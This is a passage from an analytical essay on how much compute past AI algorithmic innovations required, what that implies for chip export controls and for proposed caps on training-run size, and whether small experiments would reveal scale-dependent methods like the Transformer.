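| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The Transformer's inventors trained each of their models on a single machine with eight chips. By Barnett's figures, the whole machine was less than a tenth as fast as one H100, and large AI developers now use thousands of H100s.

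Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each research project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Counting innovations may understate how much progress such a limit would have allowed, because developing the Transformer took much less compute than the limit allows. But a developer under the same limit would have gained much less from the Transformer than one with frontier-scale compute.

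Published experiments account for only part of the compute used to develop and test an innovation. Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the innovation built on, later tests in larger models, and unpublished methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the totals aren't the minimum compute required, because researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully.

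Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew 2.5-fold a year. If this continues until 2028, the median for such innovations will be about 10^24 FLOP, and a compute limit that would have blocked little research in 2017 could block much more.

Barnett concludes that American export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for current research. Josephson expects the controls to slow progress by making large, compute-dependent advances harder to find and test. DeepSeek-V3 supports parts of both arguments. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on restricted H800s, compared with 31 million on faster H100s for Llama 3.1-405B. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek from developing important methods, but the experiments behind two of those methods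 took over a thousand times as much compute as the experiments for the Transformer.

### How long a cap on training runs would last

To prevent dangerous AI, some proposals would limit the size of training runs. MIRI's draft international agreement would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, partly on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

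Suppose a dangerous capability currently takes 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap. The cap stops working once methods have improved a thousandfold at the budgets it allows:

| Yearly gain in software under the cap | Years until the cap stops working |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 11 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.3 |

The first row uses Tillman's 13-month doubling time. Tillman argues that if past progress came mostly from scale-dependent methods, a cap would last longer than the 3-fold estimate implies, so governments would have less reason to ban or monitor research. Scher's catch-up rates are probably too high for a worldwide cap, because nobody would be training larger models for others to learn from. They are more relevant to a cap that only some countries enforce.

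The argument doesn't guarantee eleven years, because the 1.9-fold rate includes the discovery of the Transformer, and the next eight years could bring several comparable discoveries or none. Better data might also keep improving models below the cap. A government that wants the cap to hold therefore can't assume that unrestricted research is safe, though it has less reason to expect a threefold gain every year.

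Scale-dependence makes it harder to slow algorithmic progress while letting training compute grow. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Tillman discusses, would do this, with training runs growing from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. When a method's advantage grows with compute, larger budgets make it easier to notice, even in a poor implementation. Suppose researchers had missed the Transformer, and somebody now built one so badly that it wasted nine tenths of its compute. On the fitted lines, it would still be about 6 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 10^18 FLOP, and about 130 times at 10^22.

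Someone would still have to try the idea, and a regulator could make that harder by restricting who may run large experiments. But the regulator would have to stop people from using a growing number of increasingly obvious improvements.

### Would small experiments reveal the next Transformer?

Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent methods may look modest in small experiments, so researchers could miss them unless they use a lot of compute. Their own results suggest the Transformer would have been fairly easy to recognise. At a loss of 5.3 nats, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, while none of the individual components they tested improved efficiency by a factor of 2 or more.

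A single small test would have shown a large gain, but not that the gain grows with compute. Tests at a few more sizes would have been enough to show the growth, since the fitted gain rises from 3.7 to 14 as the LSTM's budget goes from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. An H100 at full speed performs 10^17 operations in under two minutes, so a university group could run even a long series of such tests.

But the researchers knew what they were looking for and had years of advice on how to train a Transformer. Removing dropout from one small LSTM was worth about as much compute as the gap between the designs at that scale. A first attempt at a new architecture, trained with the wrong learning rate, could easily have performed worse than a well-tuned alternative.

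Some changes are hard to detect in small experiments, even with good tuning. Chinchilla's split of compute between parameters and data gains almost nothing over the Kaplan rule at 10^19 FLOP, but gains a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. Reinforcement learning may show no benefit until a model solves some of its practice problems.

A new architecture could also start out worse than the old one. Suppose a design's efficiency relative to the Transformer grew as fast as the Transformer's did relative to the LSTM, but the two designs became equally efficient only at 10^20 FLOP. The new design would need 13 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP, 7 times as much at 10^17 FLOP, and 1/48 as much at 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory that ranked designs by their results at one small size would reject it. Training both designs at several sizes would show the gap closing, but the laboratory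 would still have to decide whether to trust the trend across nine orders of magnitude.
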